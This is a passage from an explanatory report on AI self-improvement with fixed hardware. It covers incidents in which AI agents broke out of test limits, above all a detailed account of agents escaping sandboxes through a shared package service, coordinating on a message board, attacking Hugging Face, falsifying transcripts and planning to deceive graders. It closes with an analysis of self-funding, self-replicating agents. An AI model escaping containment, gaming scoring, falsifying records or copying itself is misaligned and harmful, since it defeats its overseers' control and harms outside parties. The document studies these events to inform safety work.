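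Improvements in AI software are much smaller than that, but they continue. Researchers measure them using *effective compute*, the amount of hardware multiplied by the efficiency of its software. If a new training method needs only a third of the computation to reach the same level of ability, it triples a developer's effective compute without any new hardware.

Estimates of the yearly gain vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of about 2.7 times a year, usually rounded to 3, with an interval from 1.8 to 6.3. The data ended in 2023 and covered only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025)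 put the gain at about 6 times a year, but with a range from 1 to 50, where 1 means no improvement.

The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, which Karnofsky criticised. It analyses models from 2023 to 2025 and estimates a gain of 16 to 60 times a year for catching up, which means reaching a level another model has already reached. A developer who is catching up can copy published methods and sometimes train on a stronger model's answers. The estimate therefore describes how fast the computing power needed for an existing ability falls, and new abilities may arrive much more slowly.

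| What the estimate covers | Gain in one year | Effective compute on the same hardware after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, 2012–2023 | about 3 times | 9 times |
| Models compared across many tests | about 6 times (1 to 50) | 36 times (1 to 2,500) |
| Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times | 256 to 3,600 times |

A model's capability grows more slowly than its effective compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) relates computing power to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. It estimates that nine times the effective compute adds about 14 points and 36 times adds about 23. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Two years of software progress at the lower rate would multiply effective compute by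 nine, so models on fixed hardware would improve by almost as much. At that rate, a cap like Aguirre's would have to fall by two-thirds every year to keep models at the same level.

But these rates may be too high for a small machine. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the gains depend heavily on scale. Standard estimates imply a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency over ten years. For a training run of 10¹⁶ operations, which the firm's machine could finish in under two minutes, Gundlach and colleagues suggest the gain may have been only 20-fold, or about 1.35 times a year. Most of the measured progress came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run.

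On one reading, software progress would soon stall if hardware stopped growing, because new methods help only on bigger machines. Another explanation, from Cunningham and colleagues, is that developers expected more hardware every year, so they looked for methods that would suit it. With fixed hardware, they would have a reason to look for methods that suit small machines, but nobody knows how many they would find.

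Some of the gains may also have come from better training data. Epoch AI, the research organisation that publishes the capabilities index, says that better data might account for most of what researchers call algorithmic progress. A developer can buy or collect better data, but a sealed system has only the data its operator gives it or it can generate itself.

### When better software speeds up research

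More efficient software may also help researchers find the next improvement. If AI systems do the research, greater efficiency lets a laboratory run more of them on its existing machines. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that this feedback could greatly accelerate progress. In a "software intelligence explosion", the acceleration continues without new hardware.

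The feedback has to overcome diminishing returns, since researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Davidson reduces the matter to how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles.

Suppose a laboratory has accumulated 100 units of research effort, and its AI researchers add another 100 over the next year on a fixed set of machines. If doubling the total doubles efficiency twice, the same machines can now do 400 units of research a year. Doubling the total again takes another 200 units, which they finish in six months. If the first doubling instead raises efficiency by only half a doubling, the machines can do about 141 units a year, and the next 200 units take 17 months. The table assumes the laboratory installs its improvements at the end of each doubling.

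| Doublings of efficiency for each doubling of total effort | Time for first doubling of effort | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| ½ | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months |

Progress on fixed hardware speeds up if the answer to Davidson's question is more than one and slows down if it is less. The answer can also change as progress continues. If AI can improve only some of the processes in training a model, Amdahl's law limits the overall gain, just as it does when a fast program waits for a human. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates, then slows until AI can improve the remaining processes too.

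### Whether thinking can replace experiments

The example treats research as pure thinking, but researchers also have to test their ideas by training models, and fixed hardware limits how many tests a laboratory can run. Davidson calls this the best objection to a software intelligence explosion and answers it in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Forethought is a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI.

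Economists have a standard formula for how far one input can replace another. In the version that Davidson uses,

*speed of progress = [½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ]^(1/ρ),*

where *K* is computing power and *L* is research labour, both set to 1 today. If ρ is negative, each input limits what the other can achieve. One estimate for American manufacturing corresponds to a ρ of −0.4. At that value, a hundred times as much research labour would make progress only about 4 times as fast, and even unlimited labour couldn't make it 6 times as fast. At −0.2 the ceiling is 32 times, and at zero there is no ceiling.

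Davidson thinks the manufacturing figure is a poor guide to AI research. Economists usually estimate ρ where the ratio of labour to equipment varies by a factor of about two, whereas AI could increase research labour by many thousands. Their data cover factories hiring more workers, but AI researchers could also become more intelligent and think faster. Experiments would also need less computing power as software improved, because a laboratory that doubles its software's efficiency can run twice as many experiments at a given level of ability.

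A sceptic can answer that researchers can learn what they need only by running experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Davidson replies that software progress hasn't slowed over the past decade, even though laboratories have been able to run fewer and fewer experiments of that size because the biggest runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI hardware. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, this evidence is weaker than it seems, because the growth of the biggest runs may itself have produced much of the progress.

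Davidson's own guess for ρ is between −0.2 and 0, which would leave the early stages of an explosion largely unaffected. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective compute for training could grow at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware. He presents this estimate as tentative in a rough research note, and it rests mostly on his judgement about how much clever researchers could do with little computing power.

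Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to replace such judgement with data from AI companies. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, so they could examine how the companies changed their mix of computing power and labour. In the first version of their analysis, each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing power was associated with about 2.6% more research computing per employee. This suggests that computing power and labour can readily replace each other, and that plentiful AI labour could make up for scarce hardware.

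Their second version counts how many experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its biggest models. Those models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive even as computing power got cheaper. The corresponding figure is −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true figure were zero, extra research labour would achieve nothing without more experiments.

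Whitfill and Wu can't tell from their data which version is right. They had no figures for most companies' research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90% of the computing power for research and development and final training runs took 10%. An error that stayed the same every year wouldn't matter, but a change in the true ratio could distort both results. The second result is more vulnerable because assuming a fixed ratio also assumes a constant number of large experiments.

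### What developers have measured

Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast by April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. On this one task, better software let the same hardware do about 52 times as much work in the same time.

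Anthropic warns against reading this as a gain in real training, since the multiple depends on how inefficient the original program was. Engineers have usually given real training programs more attention. The effect on a whole laboratory also depends on how much of its computing power the program uses. If the program used a tenth of that power, a 52-fold improvement would let the laboratory do only about 11% more work overall.

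Gains are smaller on tasks that require judgement. Anthropic deliberately chose 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked various models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. But at 127 moments when the researcher's choice had been good, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

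In another Anthropic experiment directly relevant to the dispute about hardware, a group of Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do, at a cost of about $18,000 in computing power. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. Yet the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells. This is only one case, but it is what people who think small experiments are inadequate would expect.

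The effect on the overall pace of research is harder to measure. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, Anthropic put the model below its threshold for a dramatic acceleration due to AI and said it was "not close to substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers". In its September card, the company also found no sustained doubling of the pace of research due to AI. It estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

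A newer estimate comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined internal data from Anthropic over 11 weeks. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made research about 1.8 times as fast, so METR's estimate doesn't clearly contradict Anthropic's September finding.

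*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the test scores, and falls to 1.4 times if other companies' models are included. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Anthropic's hardware also didn't stay fixed. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but ordinary growth could still have been necessary for it.

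Cunningham of METR and his colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating without more staff or hardware. Their condition for this is that the product of three numbers exceeds one. The first is the return to research, which they set at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs had both been tripling every year. The second is how much each extra point on the capabilities index increases research effort. The third is how much efficiency raises the index, which they set at 6.5. The condition therefore holds if one more point increases research effort by more than about 15%.

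Cunningham and colleagues compared this with a survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about 4 times as productive. The benefit was roughly zero in early 2025, so this works out to about 9% for each of the 16 points gained since then. In September 2026, they therefore judged the feedback loops "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, but noted that the loops seemed to be getting stronger.

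By October, staff using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double their estimate with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Taken at face value, that doubling would pass the 15% threshold if the newer model scored less than about five points above Mythos 5. But the estimates came from informal polls, which METR considers very weak evidence. In May, METR also criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. And a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

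METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress within the next 12 months, though it has little confidence in that conclusion. In a *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also said that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The feedback has clearly grown stronger during 2026, but nobody has shown that it would continue if the supply of new hardware stopped.

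### What a confined system would need to improve itself

These measurements come from Anthropic, which has a large staff and many machines, and where people still choose most of the research directions. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that the company rated Claude as leading 26% of its AI research and development in September. None of that work was fully autonomous, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work* (2026). When Claude helps build its successor, the copy that did the work stays the same. The improvement appears in another model, and people decide whether to use that model.

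To improve itself on its sealed computer, the delivery firm's planner would need permission to change its weights or save a second set. It would also need a training program, useful data, a way to test whether the new version was better, and a way to make the machine run that version in place of the old one. The firm can withhold any of these.

The planner would have to do all this with one machine. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes between the computing power that AI research uses for training, for experiments and for running the AI researchers. A company can buy more computing power for whichever of these needs it, but the planner would have to take it from the other uses and from its work on routes.

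The machine is too slow to train a new model, but it could adjust the existing one. Training the planner on another 100 million tokens would take 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about 17 hours if the machine did nothing else. If the planner could use the machine for only one minute each morning, the same training would take 1,000 mornings. A limit on running time can therefore prevent a change that the hardware would otherwise allow. Even with enough time and access, a planner that cared about its present goals might decline to retrain itself, as Salib argues.

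The planner could also get better without any change to its weights. If it can write and keep programs, it might write a faster route-searching program once and reuse it every day. Notes about which streets flood or which customers are never home would also help. The firm could prevent this by deleting everything the planner has saved after each session, but it would lose the better routes as well.

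More often, the firm itself will raise the limit by installing a better model on the same machine. To keep the system's abilities fixed, the firm would have to refuse such updates while its competitors installed them.

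## What AI agents have done when they went past their limits

The delivery firm can cap its planner's computing power only if the planner stays on the machine the firm gave it. Since at least 2024, AI agents have gone past limits on running time, computing power and network access. Most of the published cases happened while the agents' developers were training or testing them.

### Limits on time and computing power

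An early case was the AI Scientist, a system built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI in 2024 to propose ideas in machine learning, run experiments and write papers about the results. Its developers limited how long each experiment could run. When some experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. In another run, its program kept launching new copies of itself until a person intervened. The system could do both without hacking because it had permission to edit its own experiment code and the developers had put few barriers around it.

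*Let It Flow* (2025), its developers' paper on the Alibaba agent ROME, reports that during training the agent diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency, which no instruction had mentioned, and opened a connection to an outside computer. The developers learned of the activity from firewall alerts and at first suspected an ordinary security breach.

ROME's mining is what one would expect from the argument about instrumental goals, but imitation is a simpler explanation. Criminals often mine cryptocurrency on hijacked servers, and a model trained on the many written accounts of this could repeat the pattern without any plan for the money.

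### How the Hugging Face incident began

The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI published a technical report on it on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, describes what the agents wrote to one another and why they took part. Two of the investigators work for METR and one for Redwood Research, both of which study AI safety. They had spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

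The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent is given a piece of software with a known vulnerability and has to write a working attack that uses it. To prove that the attack works, the agent has to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes with no direct internet access and meant to keep them isolated from one another. The agents could get software packages only through an internal service that they all shared. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full abilities.

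Many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

Agents had started to behave this way in training two months earlier. On 8 May, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files that it couldn't reach without the internet. It tried and failed to get online through the package service, but it left a file there. Four days later, an agent that needed a different file left a note in the service asking others to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, some had used what they learned from the notes to reach the internet.

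In late June, agents took administrator control of the package service. Their activity overloaded it on 4 July, and on 6 July OpenAI brought a rebuilt version online that blocked the flaw the agents had used. Less than 47 hours later, agents had reached the internet through the new version.

### From a message board to an attack

On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task used the rebuilt service to ask other agents for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Wijk and colleagues found that by 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never used this message board. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells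 to the public.

The agents soon worked out the correct flags without completing the tasks, and could have submitted them for full marks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scoring system would also check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to deceive the check they expected, and they attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how that check worked.

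On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet and shared them on the message board. The next day, agents began extracting private data and running their own code on Hugging Face's machines. Within 13 hours of first running code there, they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. OpenAI reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines in all and downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part. Many stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons the outside investigators couldn't establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

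OpenAI had set a budget that limited each agent's running time, but this did little to limit what the group could achieve, because the agents pooled their work on the message board. The agent that started the board passed its notes to another agent that had the same task and a much larger budget. The second agent then coordinated hundreds of others. Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the rest.

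These choices only partly fit the argument that capable agents will seek resources and protect themselves. Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. By its classification, 97 were seeking information about the scoring system or access to it, 89 were seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 were seeking shared infrastructure or credentials. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications in detail, but if the classifications are roughly right, most of the agents were looking for things that would be useful for many aims. However, the agents that sacrificed their own runs acted more like members of a team, contrary to what Omohundro's drive towards self-protection would predict.

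Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it", and carried on. But one agent refused to join, and another vetoed a plan to e-mail a researcher for access to data. None alerted a person, and the investigators found at most six that considered doing so.

The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents had inserted false outputs. These were small tests of a method for deceiving the automated scoring system, and the investigators found little sign of attempts to deceive people. OpenAI states that none of the falsification attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two accounts may refer to different records. Investigators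 still can't assume that a transcript accurately records what an agent did, because agents altered some of them.

### Who noticed, and when

Staff at OpenAI saw parts of this activity several times before they understood it, as the company's report shows:

| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The report describes no immediate response |
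| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's research network | On-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the test |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had administrator control of the package service | OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it and restarted cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a security incident | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
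| 19 July | A monitoring tool detected unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI stopped the test and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

Hugging Face therefore knew about the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The alert on 19 July came six days after the attack ended and concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's systems. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after that alert. In the meantime, agents gained administrator control of a group of research machines.

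Shutting down the models took even longer. On 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had stopped all work with the family of research models behind the attack. It then found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI could stop these agents, but first it had to notice them and find every place the models were running.

### Two claims about how far the agents got

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, says the agents didn't copy their weights or try to obtain replacement hardware. The detailed timeline in OpenAI's report shows no attempt to do either, although the report doesn't explicitly rule out copying.

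The agents ran programs on Hugging Face's computers and on one rented by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and they used the rented computer as a base for the attack. These were small programs for sending commands and collecting data, but the models stayed on OpenAI's hardware, so this was a breakout and not a case of sovereign agents. Ball adds that, if all else had failed, someone could have unplugged that hardware.

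By contrast, Stuart Russell said the agents "came back and took control of a large part of OpenAI as well", Hindustan Times reports. The attack on OpenAI's systems was serious. Agents gained administrator control of a research cluster, a group of machines that work together, and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. They also created network connections that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. OpenAI had to rebuild the cluster.

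OpenAI's report doesn't give the cluster's share of the company's computing power, and it states that the incident didn't affect customer data or products. The published evidence therefore doesn't support the phrase "a large part of OpenAI". "Came back" is also misleading, because some of the agents on 19 July ran on a different model in a separate test. They found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access.

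That detail matters more than the size of the cluster because the access the earlier agents gained outlasted their limited runs, and agents with no part in the original attack could use it. Ending an agent's run doesn't take back what it has obtained, so the operator also has to find and remove anything it left behind.

### Other cases from 2026

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September 2026, all in tests with accidental internet access. Hindustan Times outlines all four. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that real systems installed. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts before stopping. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort, failed, and then read a user's personal information on someone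 else's system.

Critics of the word "rogue" point out that an agent in such a test may only be following its instructions. These cases are therefore weaker evidence of a tendency to escape than the Hugging Face attack. They are still evidence that testers' mistakes can harm outsiders, because the models were capable enough to carry out the attacks on real systems.

The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave its agents internet access. In August, it reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Mythos 5 carried out 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol the other two. According to Hindustan Times, the models tended to use social engineering, which means manipulating people to get information or access. A network filter would not necessarily stop this, since an agent that is allowed to send messages can send misleading ones.

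On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing e-mail to an unauthorised recipient. It did this after a reset of its context, the text that a model can draw on while it works. It never ran the scripts or sent any e-mail. OpenAI said that training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in the text they read might have caused the behaviour, but it wasn't certain. If it did, a safety measure created a new danger. The agent hadn't gone past any technical barrier, so a sandbox would have given no warning.

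### Preventable faults or persistent agents?

Some people blame the Hugging Face incident mainly on poor security, and plenty of evidence supports this view. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI gave agents tasks they may have had no legitimate way to complete, let them share a service they could use to communicate, and restarted its cybersecurity tests a day after rebuilding that service. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

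OpenAI ran the test again after the incident to see how often agents attacked the surrounding systems. When it added the instructions and software that normally accompany its models in ChatGPT, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100. This is strong evidence that the behaviour depends on the setting. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the incident, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do.

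A hundredfold reduction is less reassuring when a developer runs very many agents. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each of 20,000 agents independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting an attack that others will join. At least one attack is then almost certain. If each agent's chance falls to 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one attack is still about 18%. In the real incident, one agent started the message board and one agent found the credentials that made it possible to reach Hugging Face.

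Others put more weight on what the agents had learned. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that OpenAI itself concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. OpenAI's review of past training found several cases where agents had gained by breaking the rules. In one, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it. The agent got into where the program was stored and copied it, and the training process rewarded the copy as a correct answer.

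OpenAI found that agents probed forbidden parts of their environment more and more often during one of the training runs behind the main model. The agents sent each other unauthorised messages at a roughly constant rate during that run, but serious cases, such as sharing data they weren't meant to share, rose sharply. In the test, agents with more time to reason were more likely to join the message board. OpenAI had wanted persistent agents because they are better at long and difficult work, but that persistence also led them to keep looking for another way when the permitted one failed.

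The speed of the second breakout supports this explanation too. OpenAI had found one flaw and blocked it, as good security practice requires, but agents were back on the internet within two days. If agents keep searching until they find a way out, each repair helps only until they find the next flaw. More capable agents will probably find flaws faster, although developers can use the same models to find and repair them first. A system's hacking ability is therefore one of the main factors in how hard it is to contain.

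One of the outside investigators, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last one people will get. This goes further than the evidence, because nothing in the investigation shows that later agents will succeed in hiding.

Weak security explains why the agents were able to get out, and their training explains why they tried. To prevent a repeat in the short term, developers should start with the security faults, because they already know how to fix most of them. Over several years, the training matters more. OpenAI admits that, at the scale of its training runs, it can't easily make sure that every task has a legitimate solution. Agents will therefore keep getting impossible tasks, and a developer that relies only on barriers needs all of them to hold every time.

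Outsiders can't yet check how the behaviour arose. Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI not to investigate how it arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, for much of the reading, and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. METR has called for independent investigations into root causes, according to The Decoder. These would try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies would work. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months.

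### Why these cases don't give a rate

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation that tracks reported loss-of-control incidents, counted 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, about 8% more than the previous peak of 10.5 a day in March. This increase doesn't show whether each agent had become more likely to misbehave, because the number of agents in use may also have changed. If people were using 20% more agents by August, reported incidents per agent would have fallen by about 10%. The news about Hugging Face may also have led people to report events that they would have ignored in March. The figures also don't reflect severity, since a deleted file counts the same as an attack on another company.

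The figures from the AI Security Institute are more useful because they include the runs in which nothing went wrong. Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. That rate is for particular models attempting difficult hacking tests, so we can infer little from it about an agent that books meetings. Mythos 5 took 17 unsanctioned actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, but we can't tell whether one is more dangerous than the other without knowing how many runs each model had and how many of its actions came from the same run.

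The Hugging Face incident involved many more agents, but their decisions were not independent. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. These agents had already found the board and stayed on it, often because their tasks were impossible, and they were reading one another's encouragement. In estimating how often such attacks will happen, the 700 attackers should therefore be treated as closer to one event than to 700.

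## What an AI system would need to keep itself running

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on hardware that OpenAI paid for and could switch off. According to ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents*, they earned nothing, held no funds and bought no computing power. To keep running without its operator, an agent would need an income or a supply of stolen machines. It would also have to run in enough places that no single company could switch it off.

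### Four properties and four levels

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-sovereign agent by four properties. *Operational independence* means it can work without a person overseeing it in real time. *Resource autonomy* means it can obtain and spend enough money or computing power to keep going without a fixed human sponsor. *Persistence* means it can move or copy itself between machines, which would make it hard for any one party to shut down. *Adaptive capability* means it can change its methods and tools when conditions change.

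The delivery firm's route planner has the first property if it rebooks vans overnight while the dispatcher sleeps. It would gain the second by selling route plans to other firms and paying its own server bill, which would let it keep working even if the delivery firm went bankrupt. Copies at several hosting companies would give it the third. It would have the fourth if it could find new customers after a marketplace banned automated accounts.

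Qu and colleagues arrange these properties in four levels, each of which adds something to the one before:

| Level | What the agent can do | What still stops it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use tools, on accounts and machines that a sponsor pays for | The sponsor ends the program or cancels its accounts |
| 2 | Earn enough to cover its own costs | The hosting company switches off its machine |
| 3 | Set up copies of itself on other machines | People remove copies faster than it makes them |
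| 4 | Change its own code and tactics as conditions change | The same, but the agent responds to each countermeasure |

With money alone, an agent can reach only the second level, where a hosting company can stop it no matter how much money the agent has saved. The third level is a larger change because stopping the agent then requires finding every copy of it.

An agent can reach the third level without holding the weights of the model it runs on. Qu and colleagues describe one that buys answers from an online model service that accepts cryptocurrency, and copies only its program, its memory and the keys to its wallet. This is cheap, but it can let one company stop every copy. A thousand copies at ten hosting companies would all fail if the one model service they relied on refused them and they couldn't switch to another. The sovereign agents that Dean Ball describes in Hyperdimensional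 don't have this weakness, because they hold their own weights and keep them in several places. They would need weights that anyone may download, or stolen ones.

### Who would start one

In early November 2026, news sites covered a report on sovereign agents from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. According to the Romanian news site Digi24, the report's lead author, Ben Hayum, calls the agents that attacked real organisations during security tests in the summer *persistent agents*. *Sovereign agents*, by contrast, would pursue their own survival independently of human oversight. Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) contrasts agents that go rogue on a task with agents that never stop. Hayum's persistent agents are not persistent in Qu and colleagues' sense, since the agents in the Hugging Face case never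 left their developer's hardware.

Hayum gives three ways an agent could become sovereign. Somebody could tell it to survive. Somebody could give it a task so long or difficult that it never finishes, such as making sure no parcel in the country is ever late. Or the agent could conclude that staying in existence is the best way to do its job, which is the argument about instrumental goals again.

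The second route is easy to block with a time limit. Many of OpenAI's agents had tasks that may have been impossible, but each agent could run only for a limited time. An agent would keep working on an impossible task indefinitely only if nobody set a limit or if the agent could get around it.

The first route requires only a person who wants a sovereign agent to exist, not a misaligned goal or an escape. Ball writes that he has met such people, a few of them wealthy, who told him they intend to release swarms of sovereign agents. Some see it as performance art, and others are convinced that mere computation can't be unsafe. In February 2026, the developers of a platform called Conway claimed to have created an AI that could secure its own resources, reproduce and evolve without human involvement. According to Digi24, Hayum notes that agents had limited abilities at the time but have advanced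 considerably since. The developers' claim is better evidence that people want to build sovereign agents than that anyone has built one.

Earlier experiments gave AI systems some of what they would need to keep themselves running. Truth Terminal, a chatbot, managed a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, and a project called Spore.fun let agents reproduce and compete. Qu and colleagues consider most such systems fragile because they depend on one source of income, usually the launch of a joke cryptocurrency.

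Developers may also build these agents for profit, although profit gives them a reason to keep some control. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements. In the first, each copy keeps all its earnings and the developer gets nothing. In the second, the copies share a wallet with the developer, who can take the money and can also stop the copies by emptying the wallet. In the third, each copy has a private wallet and pays the developer part of its surplus. Qu and colleagues expect the two arrangements that pay the developer to appear first. The shared wallet doesn't give the copies full sovereignty, because police who obtained the developer's keys could cut off every copy's funds.

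Governments may want agents that copy themselves but are not sovereign. Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents* describes leaked documents, first published by The Intercept, about a US Army programme at the early prototype stage. Its agents would spread through an enemy's networks like a worm, and each would destroy itself once it had dealt with its target. That safeguard would have to work in every copy. If it failed in one copy out of 10,000, a mission that made 50,000 copies would leave about five behind. Those five could be easy to remove or could cause a much larger problem, depending on how quickly they could copy themselves.

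### The condition for growth

We can work out when a group of self-funding agents would grow. Suppose each copy earns *w* dollars a day and costs *c* dollars a day to run. It spends the rest on new copies, which cost *K* dollars each to set up, so each copy pays for (*w* − *c*)/*K* new ones a day. If people shut down a share *s* of the copies every day, then

*copies tomorrow = copies today × [1 + (w − c)/K − s].*

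The number of copies therefore grows when

*(w − c)/K > s.*

Qu and colleagues state the condition more generally, as a race in which an agent must start copies faster than people take them down. The version above relates that race to prices.

In an example with made-up prices, a copy rents eight AI processors at $2 an hour each, so it costs $384 a day to run. If it earns $444 a day, it has $60 left. If each new copy costs $1,200 and all the leftover money is spent on new copies, their number would grow by 5% a day if nobody removed any. The table shows what happens when people remove copies, and how the result changes with earnings.

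| Daily earnings per copy | Share shut down each day | Number of copies |
|---|---|---|
| $444 | 3% | Doubles in about 35 days |
| $444 | 6% | Halves in about 69 days |
| $420 | 3% | Stays the same |
| $384 | 3% | Halves in about 23 days |
| $624 | 10% | Doubles in about 7 days |

Small changes in price have a large effect on growth because growth depends on the surplus, which is only a small part of what a copy earns. If earnings fall by about 5%, from $444 to $420, growth stops. The last row could represent fraud, which pays more but leads people to look harder for the agents responsible. In this example, the extra income more than makes up for the extra shutdowns.

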